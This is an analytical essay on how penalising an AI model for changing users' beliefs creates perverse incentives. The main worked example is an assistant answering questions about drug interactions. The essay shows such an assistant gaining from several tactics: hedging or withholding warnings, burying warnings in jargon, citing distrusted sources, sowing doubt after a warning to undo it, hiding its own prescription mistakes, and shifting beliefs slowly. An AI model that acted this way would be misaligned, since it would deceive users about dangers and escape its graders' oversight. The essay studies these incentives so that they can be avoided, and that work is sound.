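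A trained assistant meets half of this assumption. Training fixes its habits before any particular user arrives and rewards them on average over many questions, but users don't know those habits. If users take the assistant's words at face value, it can limit its hedging to the pairs it knows to be dangerous. A user who knew it did this would read the hedge as a warning, so hedging would not reduce the penalty. To leave that user's belief at 0.5, the assistant would also have to give the same hedge for a quarter of the pairs it knew to be safe.

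Gentzkow and Kamenica also use a different baseline. They measure the fall in uncertainty from a fixed reference belief, which need not be the receiver's prior. In the prosecutor example it is 0.5, although the judge starts at 0.3. They were thinking of costs such as running a drug trial, which don't depend on what anyone already thinks. A belief-change penalty is measured from each user's own belief, so the same way of answering is penalised differently with different users. *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2021) shows that an entropy cost measured from the prior falls as the prior becomes more dogmatic, and that assigning each experiment a fixed cost could not produce this pattern. The average penalty for the 95 per cent rule is 0.41 nats with a user who starts at 0.2 but only 0.04 with one who starts at 0.01. Measured from a fixed belief of 0.5, it would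 be 0.56 with both.

This is consistent with the finding that correcting the surest users incurs the largest charges, because the average assumes that a user who gives the danger a probability of 0.01 is wrong only one time in a hundred. When that user is wrong, moving them to 0.95 incurs a charge of 4.18 nats. If confident users are wrong more often than they think, as many are, the assistant's actual charges will be higher than the formula predicts, and it will have a stronger incentive to be vague with them.

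The model assumes that sender and receiver start from the same belief, so neither expects the receiver to move in a particular direction. This assumption fails for an assistant that already knows the medicines interact. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. The assistant can therefore expect a clearer answer to move the user a long way, so its expected charge is the 1.34 nats for a warning rather than the 0.41 averaged over warnings and reassurances.

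### Honest uncertainty

An unsure answer can be a hedge or an accurate report of the assistant's uncertainty. Suppose the assistant has found conflicting studies and puts the probability of a dangerous interaction between two medicines at 0.5. A reply that leaves the user at 0.5 is then right. If the assistant knows the medicines interact and writes the same reply, it is hedging. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what evidence the assistant had, because the transcript, the charge and the user's change of belief are the same in both.

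The penalty favours whatever the user already believes, rather than uncertainty for its own sake. If a user gives the danger a probability of only 0.05 when the studies conflict, telling them so and moving them to 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.83 nats, nearly four times the penalty for the hedge in the original example. With this user, the penalty gives the assistant a reason to sound more certain than its evidence allows, so the uninformative replies it encourages can still sound quite confident.

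A hedge can also mislead without being false. "Some medicines of this type can interact in some patients" is true of the two medicines in the example. It misleads the user because people often assume that a speaker who knew of a definite danger would have mentioned it. Some hedges are lies, such as "I'm not sure" from an assistant that is sure, but hedges that use words like "might" and "some" usually are not.

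### What hedges do to readers

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a tentative tone weakens an answer. The study showed 304 Americans factual claims and matters of opinion. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI-generated reply. A language model wrote each reply in tentative ("might", "I'm not sure"), neutral and emphatic ("undoubtedly") versions, with the content otherwise unchanged. In the factual half of the experiment the AI was always right, though participants didn't know this.

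Over both halves, beliefs moved 15.6 points towards the AI's position after a neutral reply, 13.2 after an emphatic one and 10.6 after a tentative one. An assistant could therefore reduce its charge by sounding unsure or, to a lesser extent, by overstating its case. It could also leave out detail, since replies with more facts, figures and sources moved people 3.7 points further in the researchers' regression.

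Besides shrinking the change, tentative replies were more often followed by people moving away from the AI's position. This happened in 553 cases after a tentative reply, compared with 429 after a neutral one and 425 after an emphatic one. People were about equally likely to mistake which side the AI was on in all three conditions, so confusion about its meaning doesn't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that tentative wording erodes trust. The AI was right on the factual questions, so people who lost trust in it there missed a chance to be corrected.

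Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) found in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that hedges can also protect people. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI (GPT-4.1) picks one and places it on a board the person cannot see. The AI often picked the wrong piece and reported its move with confidence. 210 people in Britain read these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78 per cent of wrong moves and 79 per cent of right ones, so the messages did not help them tell the two apart.

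Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57 per cent. For another group, the researchers also added hedges, which they could limit to wrong moves because they knew the right answers. Acceptance of the hedged moves was 34 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the same moves with the description alone. Acceptance of right moves, which were never hedged, barely changed.

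An assistant in real use has no answer key, so a final group saw hedges placed wherever the AI's own stated beliefs were most uncertain. These hedges worked less reliably. On wrong moves with a hedge, acceptance fell from 57 per cent with the description alone to 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. On wrong moves without one, it rose slightly, from 56 to 62 per cent, and people still accepted half of all wrong moves. On right moves that the AI had needlessly hedged, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 per cent. People seem to have given weight to hedges whether or not they were deserved, though this last comparison rests on only 13 moves and the researchers did not test it separately. The AI was poor at identifying its own errors. Of the moves it hedged, 69 per cent were wrong, compared with about 64 per cent of all its moves in the study. Hedges from a model that identified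 its errors better would presumably have worked better. Participants were also judging recordings, so they could not respond to a hedge by asking a question.

A belief-change penalty is largest for plain answers that would change the user's beliefs most, whether or not the assistant is likely to be wrong. If the assistant is usually right, most of those answers correct a user's mistake. The assistant would then hedge mainly on accurate answers, as happened with the 13 right moves in the puzzle study, and with the users who had most to learn from them.

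## When does the agent withhold, or answer so that nobody listens?

A hedged answer still incurs a penalty, because even a vague warning changes the user's beliefs a little. The agent can reduce the penalty to zero by withholding the warning, or by giving a plain answer that the user never takes in.

The grader gives a refusal 0 and a plain answer 1, even if nobody reads the answer. An ignored answer changes no beliefs and incurs no penalty, so its net reward is 1 at every penalty weight λ. No other reply can match that when λ is above zero, so refusal is the best choice only for an assistant that faces a high λ and has no reliable way of being ignored.

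### Searching for a safe weight

A large penalty weight can make a system do nothing, and a small one can let it do harm. Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to start with a large weight and lower it until the system does something useful, because the designer doesn't know the right value or how quickly to approach it. The system might do nothing through a million small reductions, and the next might take the weight past the useful range and into the dangerous one.

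The same thing can happen with beliefs. As the penalty weight falls, the actions with the most reward per nat of belief change become worthwhile first. If one assistant answers medical questions and can also make the sales pitch described earlier, it starts pitching when the weight falls to about 6, gives the hedged warning at about 2.7, and gives the plain warning only below about 0.36. No weight therefore makes it warn plainly without also pitching.

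Armstrong and Levinstein's main objection is that low impact may rule out useful work altogether. Even news of the AI's actions might spread and affect the development of AI, economic policy or philosophy. If the AI can predict these effects, they count towards the penalty. A system whose smallest useful act has large consequences must either do nothing or have a large impact, so the penalty's weight has no safe range.

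How strongly this objection applies to a belief-change penalty depends on whose beliefs the designer counts. If the penalty counts everybody's, it applies to all news, because news changes beliefs. Suppose the user passes the warning on to nine relatives who also start at 0.2. The total belief change then rises from 1.34 to 13.4 nats, and the plain warning is worth giving only when λ is below about 0.075. People pass on useful facts more than useless ones, so the assistant would have the strongest reason to withhold facts that matter to the most people.

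The designer can avoid this by counting only the user's own belief about the question they asked. In the medicine example, the plain answer is then best if the penalty weight is low enough. But this narrower measure would leave out a rumour that spreads from one user to thousands of people.

### Rewarding an AI for leaving no trace

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures of impact would directly reward concealment. They ask whether an AI that nobody can detect must have had little impact, and compare it to someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If all the evidence available today couldn't settle whether this person existed, they probably had very little effect on the world. The formal version takes what happens at some future time, perhaps fifty years on, and compares its probability if the AI was switched on with its probability if the AI stayed off. The impact is zero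 if the two probabilities are the same.

An ideal reasoner with access to all the data might always detect the AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein add a graded version. The reasoner receives a growing random sample of the data, and the measure is how much it needs before the evidence favours one hypothesis by about ten to one. If an AI has reorganised the world, a small sample will be enough. (This number rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so it would need the opposite sign to work as a penalty.)

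An AI can become harder to detect by doing less or by removing the evidence of what it did. Concealment would be difficult under Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, because the reasoner samples the physical world and erasing a record usually leaves other traces. Concealment is much easier under a belief-change penalty, because the AI only has to keep people from noticing.

Suppose an assistant that manages a user's prescriptions has ordered the wrong dose, and the user thinks the probability of this is 0.02. If admitting the mistake raised that probability to 0.99, the penalty would be 3.8 nats, nearly three times the penalty for the warning about the two medicines. There would be no penalty for saying nothing. Users expect fewer mistakes from an assistant with a better reputation, so its penalty for admitting one is larger.

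Armstrong and Levinstein also noticed that a coherent message is strong evidence that the AI ran. They suggest putting a second speaker in the box with the AI, such as a person or a simple chatbot, to write a message if the AI never starts. The AI would then have an incentive to imitate that speaker perfectly and withhold anything the speaker wouldn't have known. To get useful advice from such a system, they suggest exemptions from the penalty.

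### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can change the user's belief if the user knows when the assistant refuses, although we have so far assumed that it doesn't. If the assistant reassures people about every safe pair of medicines and refuses to discuss the dangerous ones, a user who knows this can infer from a refusal that the pair is dangerous, just as they could from a warning.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but can't lie. Buyers reason that a seller with three apples would have said "at least three", so a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. For the same reason, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. If sellers of different quality made the same statement, buyers would pay a price in between,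 and the better seller could earn more by revealing his quality, so every seller ends up telling the whole truth.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal them but not misreport them. If the buyer interprets every report sensibly, they treat missing information with "extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything relevant. In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only uninformative ones. Milgrom considers this equilibrium unnatural because a real buyer wouldn't ignore precise information.

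A belief-change penalty gives an assistant a much stronger incentive to say nothing informative. Suppose the same user gives a dangerous interaction a probability of 0.2, such pairs are dangerous at that rate, and, for simplicity, the user fully believes plain answers. A warning then moves the user's probability to 1 and incurs a penalty of 1.61 nats, while a reassurance moves it to 0 and incurs 0.22. Before the penalty, each plain answer earns 1 and each refusal earns 0.

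| The assistant's rule | Average task reward | Average charge if the user knows the rule | Average charge if a refusal leaves the user at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Refuse only if dangerous | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Refuse only if safe | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Refuse every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the user knows the rule, refusing only about dangerous pairs incurs the same penalty as answering everything but earns less reward, so it is worse at every positive penalty weight λ. Refusing only about safe pairs is worse still. The agent therefore does best by answering everything or refusing everything, and refusing everything is better once λ exceeds 2.

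Grossman's sellers tell the truth because each wants buyers to think more highly of his apples, but the assistant gains nothing from raising or lowering the user's belief. When it refuses every question, the user's belief stays at 0.2 whatever the truth is. The penalty is then already at its minimum, so only the task reward gives the assistant a reason to speak.

Suppose the assistant can also refuse some questions at random. Applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to these numbers shows that answering everything is best when λ is below 1.44 and refusing everything is best when it is above 4.48. In between, the assistant does best to refuse to discuss every dangerous pair and enough safe ones to disguise them. It refuses to discuss 39 per cent of the safe pairs at λ = 2 and 88 per cent at λ = 4.

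Database designers face the same problem. A database that refuses any query whose answer would expose a private record can reveal the record by refusing. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes a way to decide which queries to refuse, using only what the person asking already knows. Refusals decided this way provably leak nothing. An assistant that refused all questions about drug interactions would meet this condition, because its refusals would depend only on the question.

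Most users don't know an assistant's rule for refusing. If they learn nothing from a refusal, refusing only about dangerous pairs is the best of the four rules whenever λ is between 0.62 and 4.48. Under that rule, these users would hear every reassurance but no warnings. The assistant withholds the warnings because they are surprising rather than bad news, so if users thought most pairs were dangerous, it would give the warnings and withhold the reassurances.

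Even a user who knows the rule may not be able to tell whether the assistant is withholding something or doesn't know. Grossman assumes that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding. If an assistant knows the answer only half the time, and refuses both when it doesn't know and when the pair is dangerous, a refusal raises the user's probability of danger only from 0.2 to 0.33, for a penalty of 0.05 nats. If users expect an assistant not to know, it can therefore withhold bad news with little penalty.

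These results about the assistant are derivations, and Grossman's and Milgrom's are theorems about sellers. None of them establishes how much real users infer from a refusal, which is an empirical question.

### Agents that learned to hide

Experiments do show that a penalty on information can teach an agent to hide it. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents in small simulated worlds to maximise

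J = E[r] + βI

where r is the task reward, I measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about its goal, and β sets how much this matters. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β penalises it.

In the main version, I is the mutual information between the agent's goal and its action, given its position. To calculate it, the researchers take the KL divergence between the action probabilities under the actual goal and the action probabilities averaged over all goals, then average that divergence over training. The result equals the average change in the beliefs of an ideal observer who knows the agent's habits and watches each move. With a negative β, the objective therefore penalizes changes in an imaginary observer's beliefs. The agent, called Alice, trained alone and had no model of any real observer.

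The first world was a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. Reaching the correct corner earned 1 and reaching the other lost 1. Only Alice knew which corner was correct. When β was 0.025, she generally moved left or right at once, which revealed the goal with her first step. When β was −0.025, she went straight up for as long as possible before turning. Both routes were equally short, so she lost nothing by turning late.

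Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching Alice. Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when Alice had been trained to hide it than when she had been trained to share it. When Alice was trained with no information term, Bob's time fell in between, closer to the sharing case, so her behaviour revealed much about the goal when she was not trained to hide it.

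In the second world, Alice had to give up some task reward to delay revealing her goal. Each agent had to pick up a key before opening a door, and Alice could choose between a key for the correct door and a master key that opened both doors but lay on a longer route. Bob started closer to the doors. Without the penalty, Alice always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied with her in about 100 per cent of episodes. With β at −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of initialisations, and Bob beat or tied with her much less than half the time.

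Alice found ways to hide without being told how. But she was hiding her goal rather than facts about the world, nobody had asked her a question, and the researchers had designed the penalty to make her hide.

*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) is closer to the medicine example because its agents hide facts. They maximise reward while limiting how much each action reveals about sensitive variables, such as someone's health. The agents learned to do this in a small illustrative world, a continuous control problem and a simulation of welfare allocation based on census data.

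Cundy and Ermon explain that keeping sensitive facts from an agent isn't enough to protect privacy, since other variables may be correlated with those facts. They also point out that an agent may be able to change the world so that a fact no longer affects its decisions. For example, a program that assigns shifts could buy equipment that lets employees work regardless of their medical condition, so that the schedule would reveal nothing about their health. Their aim was privacy, so the hiding was again deliberate. Extending these findings to an assistant that withholds a drug warning is an inference.

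### Ways to be ignored

Strouse and colleagues' measure covers everything an ideal observer could infer from Alice's behaviour, and they note that a real observer may be unable to decode it all. A belief-change penalty covers only what the listener takes in. Suppose the user reads and understands the plain warning with probability a, and otherwise stays at 0.2. The grader still gives it 1, so the average net reward is

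1 − 1.34aλ.

Any reduction in a raises the score at any positive weight, because being ignored doesn't reduce the assistant's task reward if the grader doesn't notice. Hedging does reduce it somewhat, so hedging is worthwhile only above a certain weight.

The assistant could bury the warning in a long reply or in technical language. In Milgrom's simple model of limited attention, a buyer can take in only k of a salesman's N facts. The salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. An assistant avoiding a belief-change penalty would start with k facts that leave the user's belief unchanged, and put the warning about the interaction further down.

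Length alone may make a reply more persuasive, since replies with more facts persuaded people more in experiments by Hackenburg, Wu and their colleagues. The extra material in those experiments generally supported the conclusion, so an assistant trying to bury a warning would need to add material about something else.

The assistant could also give the warning too late, such as in a follow-up message that arrives after the user has taken both medicines. This reduces the penalty only if the designer measures the user's belief before the message arrives. Alice also delayed information on the grid, where her route eventually revealed the goal but left Bob less time to use it.

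The agent could also attribute the warning to a source the user distrusts. Raising the user's probability that the pair is dangerous from 0.2 to 0.95 requires a source that the user thinks is 76 times as likely to warn about a dangerous pair as about a safe one. If the user thinks the source is only one and a half times as likely to do so, the warning raises the probability to 0.27, and the penalty is 0.015 nats. The grader sees the same plain statement with a citation attached.

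Citing authorities can backfire, though the evidence for this is slight. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, scored GPT-5's messages to 32 people for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. More appeal to authority was associated with less persuasion, both in this sample and in 750 debates from another study. These are correlations, only just significant in the smaller sample, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

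Finally, the assistant could tell people what they already believe. The user in the example thinks the medicines are probably safe together, so telling them "most pairs of medicines don't interact" would be true but wouldn't change their mind. A grader who checks for the warning would not give this reply full marks, but one who scores only accuracy and tone might. If the assistant can choose which points to develop, it has the same incentive to dwell on whatever the user already accepts.

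All of these methods depend on a grader who rewards text without checking what the user learned. At λ = 0.1, cutting the chance that the user takes in the warning from 1 to 0.1 lowers the assistant's penalty by 0.12, so burying the warning stops being worthwhile if the grader deducts more than 0.12 for padding or jargon. At λ = 1, the deduction would have to exceed 1.2, which is more than the entire task reward. The argument that assistants would learn to be ignored is a derivation, and the grid experiment illustrates only the part about delay.

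### Can an assistant predict its listener?

To choose an answer that a particular user will ignore, an assistant has to predict how that user will react. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) shows how much information a planner needs to make this kind of prediction. Its agent earns reward according to what an observer believes. The agent knows the full state of its world and everything the observer sees, and it has a model of what the observer assumes about its aims and how the observer updates beliefs. It can then choose a route according to where the observer will see it. Lepers and colleagues give their agent all of this information, whereas a chatbot has to guess most of it from a few lines of text.

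Language models are moderately good at such guesses. GPT-4o, the best of the four models in Shen and colleagues' benchmark of March 2026, predicted belief shifts with a correlation of 0.46, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between people. Information about users' demographics and personality did not consistently improve the predictions. GPT-4o underestimated the shifts by 1.3 points on average, and Llama 3.1 overestimated them by 2.8.

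Prediction accuracy varied with the kind of conversation. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot tailored its messages to the user and had a harmful hidden incentive. Predictions were least accurate when the chatbot tailored its messages but had a benign incentive, with the four models' correlations ranging from 0.18 to 0.34. This is well-meant personal advice, which a designer would least want to discourage.

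The models in that benchmark were old when it appeared, but later results are no more encouraging. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged how single arguments would change people's minds, and their judgments agreed only slightly with the human labels. Some models were too resistant and others too receptive. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that demographic and personality traits had little effect on how people changed their beliefs, although some models treated these traits as important.

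A model also needs an accurate estimate of the user's starting belief, because the penalty depends heavily on it. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), the highest correlation between a model's simulated starting beliefs and those of real people was 0.31. An assistant can sometimes avoid this problem by asking the user what they think.

A model's inability to predict individual reactions well is only a partial safeguard. Training adjusts the model's habits according to their average results, so if technical language or late warnings usually produce smaller shifts in belief, training will favour them even if the model cannot predict any single user's reaction. Many people also barely change their beliefs. When Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people by how their beliefs changed during a conversation, 44 people fell into a group that moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average,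 and the other 40 moved by about 44 points.

A developer who can't survey millions of users might calculate the penalty using a language model as a simulated listener. The assistant would then learn to avoid changing the simulated listener's beliefs, but Moore and colleagues found that such simulations can react very differently from people. They compared GPT-5's arguments with a program that merely repeated that a proposition was true or false. The program moved an ordinary simulated listener 7.6 points further than GPT-5 did. In one case, the program moved the listener from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments did not move it. When the simulation explicitly tracked related beliefs, the program moved it 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did.

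A penalty calculated with an ordinary simulated listener could therefore be larger for "these medicines interact" than for a long argument for the same claim. The assistant would then learn to avoid the short, clear statements that are most useful to people, and its real effect on their beliefs could be larger or smaller than the penalty indicated.

### Paying for understanding

A grader could remove the advantage of being ignored by rewarding the agent for what the user understands afterwards. A warning that nobody takes in would then get the same reward as a refusal. But the task reward and the penalty would both depend on the same change in belief.

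Suppose the grader pays the improvement in the user's logarithmic score. For a well-calibrated user, this improvement equals the KL charge on average, so an assistant that conveys C nats of information on average has an average net reward of

C − λC = (1 − λ)C.

When λ is below 1, the penalty reduces the reward for informing people, but the assistant still does best by telling them everything it can. When λ is above 1, it does best by telling them nothing.

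Other ways of rewarding understanding bring back hedging. For example, when the reward rises linearly with the user's belief, the best reply at λ = 1 is much weaker than a plain warning. The assistant no longer benefits from being ignored, but it still has a reason to say less than it knows.

This is also a derivation, and it assumes that the grader knows the truth and can measure what the user believes. A grader with both abilities would need the penalty less. It would already punish the invented story about the medicines at λ = 0, because the story worsens the user's score.

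## Why would an agent undo the effect of what it said?

A grader may reward an answer as soon as the assistant gives it, while the designer measures the user's belief only later. In between, the assistant can offset the answer by talking the user out of it, and still keep the reward. The best-known demonstration of offsetting involves a vase rather than a belief.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

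In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent received a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and a penalty at every step proportional to the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had done nothing, the agent took the vase off, received the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

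The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every remaining step of a 20-step episode. Putting the vase back stops the penalty, and the agent keeps its reward. An agent trained with no penalty almost always left the vase alone after rescuing it, so the penalty created this problem.

The researchers tried several measures of distance. Their own, relative reachability, compares the current state x with the baseline state b by asking how much harder it has become to reach other states:

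d(x; b) = (1/N) Σ max( R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 )

The sum runs over all N possible states s. R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already in state s and shrinks with each step it would need to get there. In the baseline the vase is already broken, but an agent that has rescued it would need a few steps to break it. States with a broken vase are therefore slightly harder to reach, and this small loss was enough to make the agent put the vase back on the belt. When the penalty depended only on whether the agent could reach a state at all, the agent left the vase off the belt. It could always reverse the rescue, so the rescue incurred no penalty for it to offset.

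### Three baselines

Krakovna and her colleagues also ran a test in which a belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent's only job is to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. The researchers call it interference if the agent prevents the customer from eating the sushi.

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Vase test | Sushi test |
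|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Leaves the vase off the belt | Takes the sushi away |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start | Puts the vase back | Leaves the sushi alone |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaves the vase off the belt | Leaves the sushi alone |

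The table simplifies the results slightly. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the distance measure produced offsetting, two avoided it, and one avoided it only sometimes. With the starting-state baseline, one measure did not lead to interference, but only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo an effect because it compares each action with doing nothing from the current state. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so putting it back counts as a new change and incurs a new penalty.

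Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline as part of a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing what it would be able to achieve. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn on that goal if it took action a in state s. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing (∅):

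PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

They tested it in five small worlds, including a version of the vase test. The agent rescued the vase and left it off the belt. When they switched to the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back, as did an agent using relative reachability with an inaction baseline. With the starting-state baseline, the agent passed the vase test but stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. Because the three versions of their agent differed only in their baselines, the comparison is good evidence that the baseline causes offsetting, at least in worlds this simple. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and no assistant has such a model of its user.

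Recent papers still use comparisons of this kind. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because this baseline penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' comparison with a baseline action and adjusts the penalty weight while the system is running.

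### Talking the user back down

In the example of the two medicines, the plain answer earns 1 and moves the user from 0.2 to 0.95. Suppose the assistant then sows doubt until the user is back at 0.25. If the designer measures the belief once, at the end of the conversation, and compares it with what the user would have believed had the assistant said nothing, the charge is

0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.2) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.8) ≈ 0.0558 − 0.0484 = 0.0074 nats,

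instead of 1.34. At λ = 1, the assistant's net reward is 0.99, compared with −0.34 if it leaves the plain answer alone, 0.38 if it hedges and 0 if it refuses. Offsetting beats all three at any positive penalty weight below about 135.

A stepwise baseline compares the doubt with the belief the user held just before it, which was 0.95:

0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.95) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.05) ≈ −0.33 + 2.03 = 1.70 nats.

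The assistant has already incurred a penalty of 1.34 for the answer, so offsetting brings the total penalty to 3.04 and is never worthwhile. But the plain answer still incurs the 1.34 penalty, so the assistant has the same reasons to hedge or refuse as before.

A designer could also keep the inaction baseline and apply the penalty at every turn, as in the vase experiment. The table gives the total penalty for a ten-turn conversation in which the assistant answers in the first turn and casts any doubt on that answer in the second.

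| What the assistant does | Inaction baseline, measured at the end | Inaction baseline, charged every turn | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly and leaves it | 1.34 | 13.42 | 1.34 |
| Answers plainly, then sows doubt | 0.007 | 1.41 | 3.04 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Applying the penalty on every turn makes the total penalty for the first warning large, so the assistant would refuse to answer unless λ were below about 0.71. But if it does answer, it avoids 12 nats of penalty by undoing the answer's effect immediately. The longer the user would go on believing the warning, the more penalty the assistant avoids by ending that belief.

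The starting-state baseline is no better, and it creates a version of the sushi problem. Suppose the user will read a leaflet tomorrow that moves their belief from 0.2 to 0.9. The assistant would receive a penalty of 1.15 nats even if it had nothing to do with the change, so it has an incentive to keep the user from reading the leaflet. Under an inaction baseline, the assistant receives no penalty for the leaflet. The leaflet even reduces the penalty for the warning, since moving the user to 0.95 instead of 0.9 incurs only 0.02 nats.

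### What offsetting could look like in conversation

The simplest form is a retraction, such as "Looking at this again, the evidence is weaker than I suggested." Another is false balance, in which the assistant adds that some doctors consider the combination safe and gives this fringe view as much space as the evidence against it. The assistant could also distract the user by moving on to, say, prices and dosing times until they forget the warning. Distraction would be hard to catch from the transcript because the assistant never contradicts itself.

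Offsetting within a single reply is close to hedging. A reply that states the danger in its first sentence and undermines that warning in the next three leaves the user about as unsure as a vague reply does. It gets a higher reward than a vague reply only if the grader gives full credit for the first sentence.

The user also has to believe the doubts. A user at 0.95 thinks danger is 19 times as likely as safety, and a user at 0.25 thinks it a third as likely. To move from 0.95 to 0.25, the user must see a message they consider 57 times as likely if the pair is safe as if it is dangerous, which is nearly as strong as the original warning (76 times). A clear retraction might manage this, but vague doubts would not. Weak doubts would still reduce the charge, though. A message the user considers only four times as likely if the pair is safe moves them from 0.95 to 0.83 and cuts the charge from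 1.34 to 0.91 nats.

If users knew that the assistant followed every warning with the same doubts, they would learn nothing from the doubts and their belief would stay at 0.95. Offsetting, like selective hedging, therefore works only on people who don't know about the habit.

The vase experiment also suggests a worse possibility, that an agent might undo its effect repeatedly to earn more reward. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that in the first version of the vase world, the agent moved the vase on and off the belt repeatedly. It earned a reward each time the vase left the belt, so the researchers changed the environment to stop the agent from catching the vase again. An assistant rewarded for every correct answer could likewise warn the user, persuade them that the warning was wrong and then warn them again. If the penalty were measured only once, at the end, each round would earn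 another reward of 1 without adding to the penalty.

### The pink cars

In an older thought experiment, an AI must paint every car pink and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. People's surprise at their pink cars is an effect on the world, and the AI could reduce it by interfering with their eyesight so that they don't notice the color. In a similar example, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

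Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would exempt too much. If the AI paints the cars with self-replicating nanomachines that then consume everything nearby, that destruction also follows from completing the task. Another option is to exempt only typical consequences. The owner noticing would be exempt, because almost any way of painting a car pink leads to that, but destroying the neighbourhood would not, because very few ways do so. This rule works badly when the AI is told to shut down a nuclear power station, because people want it to leak less radiation than a typical shutdown would.

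If an AI repainted every car, the owners' surprise would make up all of a belief-change penalty but only a small part of a general impact penalty, which would also count billions of other changes. Under the belief-change penalty, the AI would be penalized only when somebody noticed, so it would have a much stronger reason to interfere with people's eyesight.

### Distance travelled and displacement

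Someone who walks a mile from home and back has travelled two miles, but their displacement is zero. A single measurement against an inaction baseline penalizes displacement, so an agent can remove the penalty by undoing its effect. In an online discussion about penalizing manipulation, one commenter worried that an AI might manipulate people heavily and then force them to give the answers they would have given anyway, and suggested that impact may be more like distance travelled. Turner and colleagues also describe their penalty as a distance travelled.

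A designer can penalize displacement without meaning to. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a penalty that, at each step, adds any increase in the agent's distance from the baseline and subtracts any decrease. Increases and decreases cancel over time, so the total depends only on where the agent finishes. In the medicine example, the warning would add 1.34 nats to the assistant's penalty and the doubt would subtract 1.33.

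A stepwise KL penalty also penalizes moving the user's belief back, but it doesn't measure the distance travelled either, because the total depends on the number of steps. Moving the belief from 0.2 to 0.95 in one message incurs a penalty of 1.34 nats, while stopping at 0.5 on the way reduces the total to about 0.72. With fifteen messages that each add five percentage points, the total is about 0.11 nats, and it approaches zero as the steps get smaller and more numerous. This happens because KL divergence grows slowly at first, and a stepwise baseline resets it to zero with every message.

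The lower penalty for gradual change matters for manipulation, because a system that shifted someone's views a little each day for a year would incur almost no penalty, while a plain one-sentence warning would incur the full penalty. A distance measure in which small steps add up to the total would remove this difference. In percentage points, for example, moving from 0.2 to 0.95 counts as 75 points however many messages it takes, and returning to 0.25 adds another 70.

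### Effects that arrive later

A stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is intact, so little has changed. By the time the vase hits the ground, the agent's latest action makes no difference, so the baseline includes the broken vase too.

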